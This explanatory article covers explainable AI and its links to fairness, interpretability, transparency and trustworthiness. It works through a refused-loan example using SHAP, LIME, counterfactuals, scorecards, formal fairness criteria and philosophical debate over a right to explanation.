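# Explainability of AI decisions and its links to fairness, trustworthiness and interpretability

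## What do explainability, interpretability, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness mean?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities make many decisions about people with the help of machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The resulting models can be hard to follow, even for the people who built them, and someone who is turned down may learn little about why. Two largely separate research fields have grown up around this problem. Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for giving reasons for a model's outputs, and algorithmic fairness studies whether those outputs treat people and groups equitably. A system can be explainable, interpretable, transparent, fair or trustworthy without being all five, but writers in both fields, and in law and policy, often use these terms as though one property implied the rest.

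### The refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model with three inputs: yearly income, existing debt and postal district. The model computes a score, which is the applicant's estimated percentage chance of repaying. The bank lends to anyone who scores 70 or more, and the average applicant scores 75. One applicant earns €28,000, owes €12,000 and lives in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. She scores 60, and the bank refuses her. Ethnicity is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which law or morality forbids discrimination. The model has no input for ethnicity, but postal district is a *proxy* for it, an input that carries information about a protected attribute.

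An *explanation* is an account, given to someone, of why a system made a particular decision. *Explainability* is the degree to which a system's decisions can be explained in this way. The bank might run a complicated, secret model alongside a separate program that correctly tells the applicant that her district counted against her. She then has an explanation, but the decision still penalises her for where she lives, and the model may be wrong half the time and impossible for anyone at the bank to follow.

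An *interpretable model* is one whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a short rule list or a small scorecard. An *opaque model* is one that people cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Suppose a bank buys a "risk index" from a data broker and refuses every applicant whose index exceeds 50. A clerk can easily apply that rule, so the bank's model is interpretable. But nobody at the bank can explain why an applicant's index is 62, customers aren't told about the index, and nobody has checked whether it predicts default or disadvantages one group more than others.

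*Transparency* means disclosing that a system is used, what data and rules it uses, and what results it produces. A bank could publish its training data, the millions of parameters in its neural network and its approval rates by district, and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her. The published figures might also reveal frequent errors and large differences in approval rates between districts.

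*Fairness* roughly means treating people and groups without unjustified differences; the formulas come later. A neural network can pass common statistical tests of fairness even if it gives no reasons for its decisions, its owner discloses nothing about it, and its predictions are too poor to rely on. For example, it could approve the same share of loan applicants from every ethnic group and have the same error rates for each, while predicting repayment only slightly better than chance.

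A system is *trustworthy* for a particular purpose if its properties make it right to rely on it for that purpose. A bank's treasurer who wants to predict the losses on next year's loans may rightly rely on a secret and complex model whose forecasts have been accurate for ten years. But a loan applicant has no comparable reason to rely on the model's assessment of her, because its forecast of total losses can be accurate even if it overestimates the risk of one group and underestimates that of another.

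### How three standard sources divide the vocabulary

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) set off much of the debate over these terms. Lipton observed that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covered several different ideas. He sorted these into two categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the model works, and it has three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it settles on a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation means extracting useful information from a trained model, which may not reveal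 how the model works. The broker's index is simulatable but not decomposable, because its single input means nothing to the person applying the rule.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes these terms differently in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, released in January 2023. In this guidance, transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. NIST reported in 2026 on its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* that it was revising version 1.0, but no revised text had appeared by early December.

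In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on the subject. ISO/IEC (2025) criticise the field's "terminological inconsistency" and decline to separate explainability from interpretability. They use explainability as the umbrella term for whatever enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. They treat transparency as a separate concept, which they define as communicating appropriate information to the people concerned.

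| Word | Lipton | NIST | ISO/IEC | Meaning adopted here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | No separate sense; post-hoc explanation is one branch of interpretability | A representation of the system's mechanisms ("how") | Whatever lets an audience grasp the reasons for behaviour | Degree to which decisions admit explanations |
| Interpretability | Umbrella word | The meaning of an output in its context ("why") | Same as explainability; "intrinsic" if the model's own structure is intelligible | Property of a model that people can follow directly |
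| Transparency | Understanding of the model's mechanism | Availability of information about the system | Communication of appropriate information | Disclosure of facts about the system |
| Fairness | A motive for wanting interpretability | Equality and equity, with harmful bias under management | Fairness frameworks out of scope | Several criteria, set out below |
| Trustworthiness | Several senses of "trust" | A bundle that includes explainability and fairness | Ability to meet expectations verifiably | Properties that make reliance right |

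These differences in definition affect what counts as compliance. A ten-line scorecard that the bank keeps secret is transparent under Lipton's definition but not under ISO/IEC's. A neural network with exhaustive public documentation is transparent under ISO/IEC's definition but not under Lipton's. A letter telling the applicant that she owed too much for her income falls under interpretability for NIST, whose guidance on interpretability recommends describing why a system made a particular prediction. ISO/IEC classes the same letter under explainability.

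The disagreement about trustworthiness matters more for the argument. NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, next to validity, safety, security, accountability, privacy and fairness. On that definition, adding explanations to a system improves one component of its trustworthiness without any need for an experiment. ISO/IEC instead treat explainability as a means of evaluating whether a system is trustworthy, which leaves open whether it works for that purpose. The meaning adopted here also leaves that open. Unlike the ISO/IEC definition, it does not tie trustworthiness to people's expectations, since a system can meet low expectations and still be bad to rely on.

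ISO/IEC use "explanation" to cover both a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a *justification*, which identifies grounds sufficient for the decision, whether or not they played any part in it. The bank could therefore tell the applicant that a debt of €12,000 is reason enough for refusal, even if the model had responded mainly to her district, and ISO/IEC would still class the statement as an explanation. It would lack *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did.

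### Forms of explanation

Advocates of some models say these models can be understood without a separate explanation tool. Lipton reports that the credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results. For opaque models, researchers have developed *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces from the finished model. Four forms of these explanations recur in the literature.

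**LIME**, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one case with a simple linear formula. It generates many altered copies of the applicant, with more income, less debt or another district, and runs each copy through the model. It then weights the copies by their closeness to the real applicant and fits a linear model with few terms to the scores. For the refused loan, the fit might show that each extra €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 1.5 points, each extra €1,000 of income raises it by 1.2, and the district lowers it by 4. LIME works however complex the bank's formula is, because it uses only the formula's outputs. The coefficients hold only for cases close to this applicant, and the user has to decide how close.

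**SHAP**, from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, also gives each input a number for its contribution, which makes both methods *feature attributions*. Its rule comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the value of input $j$ as

$$\phi_j(f,x)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v_{S\cup\{j\}}(x)-v_S(x)\bigr]$$

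Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $j$, and $v_S(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ is the average score among people who share the applicant's values on the inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in that average when $j$ joins the subset. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. Take these averages for the loan:

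| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Income | 71 |
| Debt | 69 |
| District | 72 |
| Income and debt | 64 |
| Income and district | 67 |
| Debt and district | 66 |
| All three | 60 |

Adding the district first lowers the average by 3 points (weight 1/3). Adding it after income lowers the average by 4 and after debt by 3 (weight 1/6 each), and adding it last lowers it by 4 (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is −3.5. The same arithmetic gives −5 for income and −6.5 for debt. The three values add up to −15, the difference between the applicant's score of 60 and the average of 75. SHAP values always add up to this difference, a property called efficiency. They also satisfy symmetry (inputs that contribute identically get equal values), dummy (an input that never changes the average gets zero) and additivity (the values for a sum of two models are the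 sums of their values).

A **counterfactual explanation** states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For example, the applicant would have received the loan with debts of €5,000 instead of €12,000. To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the input $x'$ closest to the applicant's own $x$ that the model approves. "Closest" depends on how the programmer weighs a euro of debt against a euro of income, so there are usually several answers, and an income of €37,000 might also have led to approval. Counterfactuals are directly relevant to *recourse*, a way for a person to get a better decision next time by changing their circumstances. Recourse differs from *contestability*, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Lipton argued that an explanation supports contestability only if it rests on claims that someone could prove false and comes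 with a way of changing the decision if they do.

**Anchors**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2018, are rules that are sufficient for a decision in cases similar to the one being explained. An anchor for the refusal might be "income under €30,000 and debt over €10,000", if the model refuses at least a given percentage, such as 95%, of similar applicants who fit the rule, whatever their district. The designer sets the percentage, and the method searches for a rule that reaches it and covers many people.

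These forms of explanation can all describe the model correctly yet give the applicant different impressions. The anchor does not mention her district because her income and debt were enough for rejection at any address. For the same reason, no counterfactual changes only her district. SHAP nevertheless attributes 3.5 of the 15 missing points to the district. A bank that is allowed to choose the form of its explanation can therefore choose whether the proxy appears in it.

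LIME, anchors and counterfactuals are *local* explanations, meaning that each explains one decision. SHAP values are local too, though analysts often average their sizes over many applicants to rank the inputs. That ranking is *global*, as is a complete list of the model's rules, because both describe how the model generally behaves. A global statement, such as that debt affects scores more than any other input, may be useless to a debt-free applicant whom the bank refused for low income. A local explanation may not hold for other cases, even very similar ones. Lipton noted that a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most influence an image classifier, can change greatly when a single pixel moves.

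An explanation also describes only one model. Equally accurate models can give different decisions about the same person, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Another bank with an equally accurate model might therefore have approved this applicant, but she could not learn that from an explanation of the first bank's model.

### Formal criteria of fairness

*Group fairness* means equality between groups in some statistic of the decisions. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay. *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates for any two groups $a$ and $b$:

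$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=b)$$

*Equalized odds* requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome, separately for those who would repay and those who would not:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,\,A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,\,A=b)\quad\text{for } y\in\{0,1\}$$

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ, meaning when one group has a larger share of repayers than another. A model that distinguishes repayers from defaulters better than chance, with the same error rates in both groups, must approve a larger share of the group with the higher repayment rate. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, and the bank approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each, it approves 76% of the first group and 62% of the second. Calibration, the requirement that a given score mean the same chance of repayment in every group, also generally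 conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. In practice, lenders face a further difficulty because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

*Individual fairness* compares persons and requires similar people to receive similar outcomes:

$$d_{\mathcal{Y}}(f(x),f(x'))\le L\cdot d_{\mathcal{X}}(x,x')$$

The function $d_{\mathcal{X}}$ measures how different two applicants are in respects relevant to the decision, $d_{\mathcal{Y}}$ measures how different their outcomes are, and the constant $L$ limits how large the second difference may be relative to the first. Nearly all the moral judgement lies in choosing $d_{\mathcal{X}}$. Suppose someone with the same income and debt but a different address scores 66. If address is irrelevant to creditworthiness, the distance between the two people is zero, their scores should be identical, and the model fails the fairness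 condition. If the bank can persuade a regulator that address is relevant, the distance is positive and the six-point gap may be allowed.

### Procedural fairness, perceived fairness and trust

A model can satisfy such formulas and still reach its decisions in a way that many people would reject. *Procedural fairness* concerns how a decision is reached, as distinct from its outcome. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate it with two hypothetical loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, so the outcomes look equal, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They also call this unfairness of the explanation, which conflates the criteria the model applied with the explanation of them. An unfaithful explanation could show equal treatment where the model applied unequal criteria, or the reverse.

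*Perceived fairness* is how fair people believe a decision or system to be. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024), which covers 175 articles, distinguishes it from the formal criteria because the two may differ and have to be measured differently. An auditor can compute demographic parity from a table of decisions, but finding out whether loan applicants feel fairly treated requires asking them. Their answers may concern the result, the procedure or how the bank communicated with them, which Deck and colleagues call the distributive, procedural and informational dimensions. A courteous letter with clear reasons could make a refusal seem fairer on the informational dimension without any change to the model.

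Trust is an attitude that people can hold with or without good grounds, so it differs from trustworthiness much as perceived fairness differs from fair treatment. Lipton found the word used in several senses in the literature. If trust means confidence that a model predicts accurately, a record of accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may instead mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, which can happen whether or not the model is any good. It may also mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A model that errs only where a human would also err can be put in charge without loss, while one that errs on easy cases needs a supervisor. Lipton's example was crime forecasting, where the police might trust a model to predict accurately but not to account for racial bias in its data. A bank manager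 could hold the same divided view of the lending model, and the applicant could distrust it altogether, but neither attitude changes how often the model is wrong about people from her district.

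## Why is explanation thought to make decisions fair and trustworthy?

Courts, public offices and employers gave reasons for their decisions long before anyone automated such decisions. Most arguments for explaining a model's decisions are adapted from older arguments about officials and managers. These arguments rest on different ideas of what an explanation is for, so they support different kinds of explanation.

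### Fair procedures

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. Applied to the refused loan, they require roughly the following:

- **Consistency:** the bank applies the same rules to every applicant, this month and next.
- **Bias suppression:** prejudice and self-interest do not influence the decision.
- **Accuracy:** the bank relies on correct information.
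- **Correctability:** someone can reverse a mistaken refusal.
- **Representativeness:** the rules take account of the concerns of the people they affect.
- **Ethicality:** the procedure respects accepted moral standards.

Explanation can help people check the six, although it is not one of them. If the bank tells the applicant that a debt of €12,000 counted against her, and she owes only €2,000, she has found an inaccuracy. If it tells her that her district counted, she has grounds to suspect bias. Deck and colleagues accept that explanation methods can sometimes help with bias suppression, but add that correctability and ethicality require other measures, such as an appeal process and openness about the values behind the system.

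Explanation has a more direct role in informational fairness, a dimension of fairness from Jason Colquitt's work in organisational psychology (2001). *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) summarises the test as whether the decision-maker communicates truthfully and thoroughly. Explanation is therefore part of informational fairness by definition, but this does not establish whether it improves the decision or the procedure.

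### Informed self-advocacy

Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that much of the literature on explainable AI is about what explanations are and how to build them, while far less is about why anyone should have a right to one. The best-known answer to that question starts from cases like that of Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

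Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. To count as a right, the limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest behind a right to explanation is *informed self-advocacy*, which is people's ability to represent their interests to those who make the rules, adapt their behaviour to existing rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. Criminal punishment is the clearest case, because a state cannot legitimately punish people who had no chance to learn its laws and obey them.

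Vredenburgh wants two kinds of explanation that LIME and SHAP don't provide. To influence a rule or challenge its use, people need a *normative* explanation, meaning the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need a *causal* explanation of what generally produces the result that the rule rewards, such as what leads borrowers to repay. Neither traces how the model computed one person's score. In the loan case, the bank would give a normative explanation by saying that it scores people partly by postal district and why it thinks this is appropriate. The applicant could dispute that reason, but she couldn't learn it from a SHAP value of −3.5.

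Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing is not enough without an explanation, citing the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known that a red score was worth contesting.

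Cost is a harder problem, because a simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, while a detailed one may be expensive to produce and impossible for a layperson to use. Vredenburgh proposes a high-level description of the rules, together with free expert advisers who work much as caseworkers do in welfare offices. A high-level description proved useful in Australia, where a government program estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised this rule, recipients could correct mistakes without an explanation of how the program had handled their own files.

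The philosopher Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation cannot help someone overturn a decision they have no way to appeal, and that making a scarce good easier to obtain may sometimes do more for fairness. But in a 2020 interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vredenburgh warned against leaving the matter to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An analysis that ignores the moral importance of explanations could favour current practice, in which US employers need not explain why they fire people.

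### Public justification

According to the self-advocacy argument, the bank owes its explanation to the applicant. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that people with power also owe explanations to the political community as a whole. He is concerned with power as one-way control, which AI can concentrate among a few people. One of his examples is COMPAS, a secret algorithm that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. The chief executive of the company that owns it could affect dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to change its definition of fairness.

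Lazar argues that to justify such power, those who hold it need legitimacy and authority as well as good aims. They use power legitimately when they use it within limits, under consistent public rules and subject to challenge, and they get authority from the people over whom they exercise it. Lazar thinks it almost true by definition that a state would lack both if its citizens could not possibly find out whether it met all these standards, even if it did. He concludes that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether others are using power properly. Where the powerful rely on computational systems, they can usually meet this *publicity requirement* only by explaining how they use those systems.

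A letter to one refused applicant would not meet this requirement, because it could not show the public whether the bank treats similar applicants alike. Published rules, approval rates by district and an independent audit would come closer to meeting it. Lazar's argument therefore supports transparency at least as strongly as it supports explaining individual decisions.

### Trust and reliability

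Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right to an explanation on trust between companies and the people whose data they use. People who consent to the use of their data can't foresee everything an algorithm will later do with it. On this view, consent depends on trust that continues after the agreement, and a company has to maintain that trust by explaining what it did.

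This gives companies a reason to explain themselves, but it doesn't establish that an explanation is good evidence of a reliable system. Huang and Grote (2026) describe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* how developers normally get such evidence by testing the model on cases it did not see in training. If those cases resemble the ones the model will be used on, its error rate is a good guide to future performance, even if nobody understands how the model works.

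The argument for explanation is stronger when new cases differ from the original data. The population may change, or the model may have relied on a pattern that held only in the original data. An explanation might then expose the weakness before the bank loses money. But Huang and Grote report the view that explanations are best used as a sanity check, and that preparing the data better or automatically detecting unfamiliar cases solves the problem more efficiently.

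### Objections to a right to explanation

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good reasons to want explanations, but doubts that automated systems can provide what they need. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage and says that the applicant's lack of a long loan history made the difference. This may help the applicant plan, but it doesn't reveal whether the lender uses loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing or because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably a less fair basis. To judge whether the decision is fair, the applicant also needs to know why the lender uses that criterion.

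Taylor argues that a model has no reasons of its own to give, and that complex models may not yield reliable information even about which factors made the difference to a decision. A right to this information would also subject banks, hospitals and governments to far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works.

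The comparison with clouds works better against explanation software than against Vredenburgh, who wants institutions to give the reasons. The bank decided to use postal district and can explain why. Taylor notes that institutions often keep such reasons secret too, but a right to explanation would restrict that secrecy. The burden on institutions remains a serious objection.

Judging decisions by their outcomes also has a weakness, because it can miss errors in individual cases. A study of a bank's approval rates might show that it refuses too many people from one district, but an applicant could not learn from the study that the bank had recorded her debt incorrectly. Huang and Grote object more generally that outcome-based proposals leave out individual agency, and Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes could protect autonomy.

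Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject this right in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the good it is meant to provide. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Philosophical argument can't settle how rare they are, because that is an empirical question.

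Explanation may also make some decisions worse. Cordasco et al. argue that requiring a full explanation would systematically reduce the quality of decisions whose criteria people have to discover as they go, which might include filling an unusual job. They argue that this applies to both human and AI decisions. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in some cases.

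Other philosophers keep a duty to explain or justify decisions but base it on something else. Huang and Grote cite Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) and Dishaw (2025) as holding that the right to explanation needs a more fundamental basis than self-advocacy. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl base the right on a duty to give people proper consideration, which a decision-maker may violate by relying on an opaque system. In *The Right to Justification*, Dishaw holds that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. Lazar sees his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's.

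These grounds require different things of the bank. To support self-advocacy, it must give the applicant usable rules and perhaps an adviser. Under Dishaw's account, it must tell her why it refused her in particular. If it owed her proper consideration and didn't give it, explaining the refusal afterwards would not make up for that.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

People often can't explain their own decisions accurately either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher's observation that a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven, dishevelled one. The checker may not know that appearance mattered, and may sincerely give another reason. Institutions accept such reasons without investigating what happened in the person's brain.

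Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to explanation. They object to rules that require access to a model's inner workings, because nobody asks for the equivalent from humans. They recommend explanations like those people give for their own actions, which refer to beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of describing behaviour the *intentional stance*.

According to Taylor, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. One reason is that a flawed model can affect every applicant at every branch, while a loan officer's dislike of unshaven applicants affects only that officer's customers. Another reason, Vredenburgh argues, is that explanations are cheaper to obtain from algorithms than from people, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict.

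The charge of a double standard also doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's main argument, which covers any unavoidable hierarchy, automated or not. She opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which an entirely human legal system arrests and executes Josef K. without telling him the charge. If loan officers often give false reasons for their decisions, that may justify checking them more closely rather than accepting false reasons from a model.

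### What 175 research articles claimed

Deck and colleagues examined how researchers connect explanation with fairness. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and a preprint server for articles that combined terms for explanation, fairness and AI. By September 2022 they had 1,003 records. They kept articles from 2016 onwards that studied both subjects and made an explicit claim about how they are related, which left 122. They then followed citations to and from these articles, which brought the total to 175.

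They then extracted the claims, noted the context and evidence for each, and grouped them over several rounds into seven categories. The table gives the number of articles the survey lists for and against each claim. Some articles appear on both sides.

| Claim about explanation | Kind of fairness | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps achieve fairness | Unspecified | 17 | 2 |
| It lets people report on fairness | Formal criteria | 61 | 10 |
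| It lets people analyse the sources of unfairness | Formal criteria | 44 | 2 |
| It lets people reduce unfairness | Formal criteria | 39 | 2 |
| It informs human judgments of fairness | People's own moral and legal standards | 48 | 39 |
| It improves perceptions of fairness | Perceived fairness | 22 | 7 |
| It lets people put their own ideas of fairness into practice | Subjective notions, not formalised | 21 | 2 |

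The totals show how often researchers made each claim, but they are poor evidence that the claims are true. Only 29 of the 175 articles included studies of people, although most of the claims concern what people can do with explanations. Far more articles evaluated technical methods or made conceptual arguments. The claim about human judgment was the most disputed, partly because critics feared that misleading explanations could hide unfairness.

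Deck and colleagues concluded that many of the claims were vague. For example, one article called understanding a system's inner workings a precondition for fairness, but it is unclear why it would be one for someone who cares only about fair outcomes.

Other claims lacked a moral argument. Many articles treated any use of a protected attribute as unfair, without saying why. Suppose a college uses test scores to predict how well applicants will do, and richer applicants can pay for training and retake the test. The same score may then mean different things in different groups, and a model that accounts for group membership could be fairer to poorer applicants. Articles that promised to improve perceptions of fairness often did not explain why this would be good if the system was unfair.

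The survey also found claims that overstated what explanation methods can do. LIME and SHAP, for example, do not give human overseers reliable guidance for making outcomes fairer across groups. Deck and colleagues ask researchers to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method is supposed to improve it, and who benefits.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful

The broadest claim in the survey covers three different assertions. One, made by some writers, is that explanation is *necessary* for fairness, so a single fair but unexplained decision would disprove it. This is false for group fairness, because an unexplained model can pass the statistical tests, though it is true by definition for informational fairness. Vredenburgh and Lazar defend a narrower version, that powerful institutions generally need to explain themselves to be legitimate. Equal approval rates alone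 would not be enough to refute their arguments.

Other writers treat explanation as *sufficient* for fairness. One article in the survey described explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". A single decision that is well explained but unfair would disprove this, and a bank that openly deducts points for living in a minority district could make one. Vredenburgh does not make this claim, since she thinks people also need a way to appeal.

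The weakest claim is that explanation is *useful*, meaning that it makes fair decisions more likely or unfair ones easier to find and correct. Testing this requires comparing people who receive an explanation with people who don't. If Karlan and Kugelberg are right that other means often work better, researchers should also compare explanation with alternatives such as audits and appeals. A positive result for one method, audience and kind of fairness may not hold for another.

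The claim that explanation makes decisions trustworthy can likewise mean that explanation is necessary, sufficient or merely useful. It is not necessary for every kind of reliance, as the bank treasurer's secret but accurate model shows. Nor is it sufficient, because a clearly explained model can still predict badly. Explanation is useful if it helps people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. Increased trust would not show that it does, because people might come to trust both kinds of system more.

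## Does an interpretable model explain its decisions?

A bank could avoid explaining an opaque model by using one that people can follow directly. Suppose it replaces its lending model with this scorecard and publishes it:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Yearly income | Under €20,000: 10. From €20,000 to €34,999: 20. €35,000 or more: 32 |
| Existing debt | Under €6,000: 40. From €6,000 to €14,999: 28. €15,000 or more: 10 |
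| Postal district | Group A: 18. Group B: 12 |

The bank adds up the points, treats the total as the percentage chance of repayment, and lends if it is 70 or more. The applicant gets 20 points for her income of €28,000, 28 for her debt of €12,000 and 12 for her district. She scores 60, as before, and the bank refuses her the loan.

### What the applicant can learn from the scorecard

The scorecard is simulatable in Lipton's sense, because she can do the whole calculation herself. She can see that debts under €6,000 would bring her score to 72, that an income of €35,000 would do the same, and that moving to a group A district would bring it only to 66. She could not work out how much debt to pay off from a letter that only named debt as the main reason.

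Whether a model is simulatable depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, since a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. With a large decision tree, an applicant might understand each of the six questions that led to her refusal, yet have no idea how the tree's other thousand branches treat other people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, counts ordinary decision trees as simulatable only when their depth is limited.

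The scorecard is not fully decomposable. The income and debt rows have an intuitive meaning, but "group B" means nothing to the applicant until the bank tells her how it sorted the districts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats every simulatable model as decomposable. The data broker's risk index is a counterexample because it is simulatable but not decomposable.

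Meaningful inputs can also be misleading. In one of Lipton's examples, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the 12-point gap between the two lower debt bands describes how past borrowers differed, given the other inputs, but doesn't show that paying off debt would make this applicant a safer borrower.

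Algorithmic transparency concerns how the bank arrived at the points. If the bank used a well-understood fitting method, an auditor could rerun that method on the same data to check that nobody had adjusted the points by hand. This gives the applicant some protection, but she can't use it to check her score or plan her next application.

### What a complete scorecard leaves out

Like the refused borrower in Taylor's mortgage example, the applicant still can't tell why the lender uses a particular input, in her case the postal district. The cut-off of 70 depends on the bank's finances. Suppose the bank earns €1,500 on each repaid loan and loses €3,500 on each default. It breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment, since 0.7 × 1,500 = 0.3 × 3,500. If it earned €2,500 instead, it would break even at about 58% and could lend to the applicant at a profit with the same 60 points.

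The bank also decided what the model should predict. If it counts anyone who is ever 90 days late as a defaulter, the scorecard will penalise people who resemble customers who paid late but in full, even though the bank may have made money on those customers. Vredenburgh's normative explanations, which only the bank can supply, would cover choices like these.

A different scorecard, such as one without a district row, might have been just as accurate. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) discusses additive models, which, like the scorecard, add up separate contributions from the inputs. Several such models can predict about equally well and still show quite different patterns.

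### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for interpretable models. She argues that organisations should build them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it is wrong in one case out of ten and nobody knows which, people can't rely on it in any particular case.

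This argument works best against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. An explanation of one decision can be exactly true without replacing the model. The bank can run its opaque model again to confirm that it would have approved the applicant if their debts had been €5,000. Rudin objects that the "smallest" change needed for approval may differ from person to person. This objection concerns how useful the statement is, and the statement could still be accurate.

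She also gives practical reasons, one being that people can combine an interpretable model with information it doesn't use. The secret COMPAS score, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A loan officer who can read the scorecard knows that it doesn't count a signed offer of a better-paid job, and can work out how many points the new salary would add. Another reason is that models with fewer inputs are less prone to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter 1% of inputs wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a scorecard with three inputs.

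Finding a model that is both short and accurate is a hard computational problem. One version, which Rudin sets out, looks for the model $f$ in a family $\mathcal{F}$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the model gets wrong. The size might be the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. With $\lambda=0.01$, the search adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. An algorithm called CORELS solved this problem for criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and produced three rules. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that their error rates were similar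 to those of COMPAS.

The comparison is good evidence that courts don't need a secret model, but weaker evidence that they don't need a complex one, because according to Rudin, COMPAS would itself be interpretable if its owner published it.

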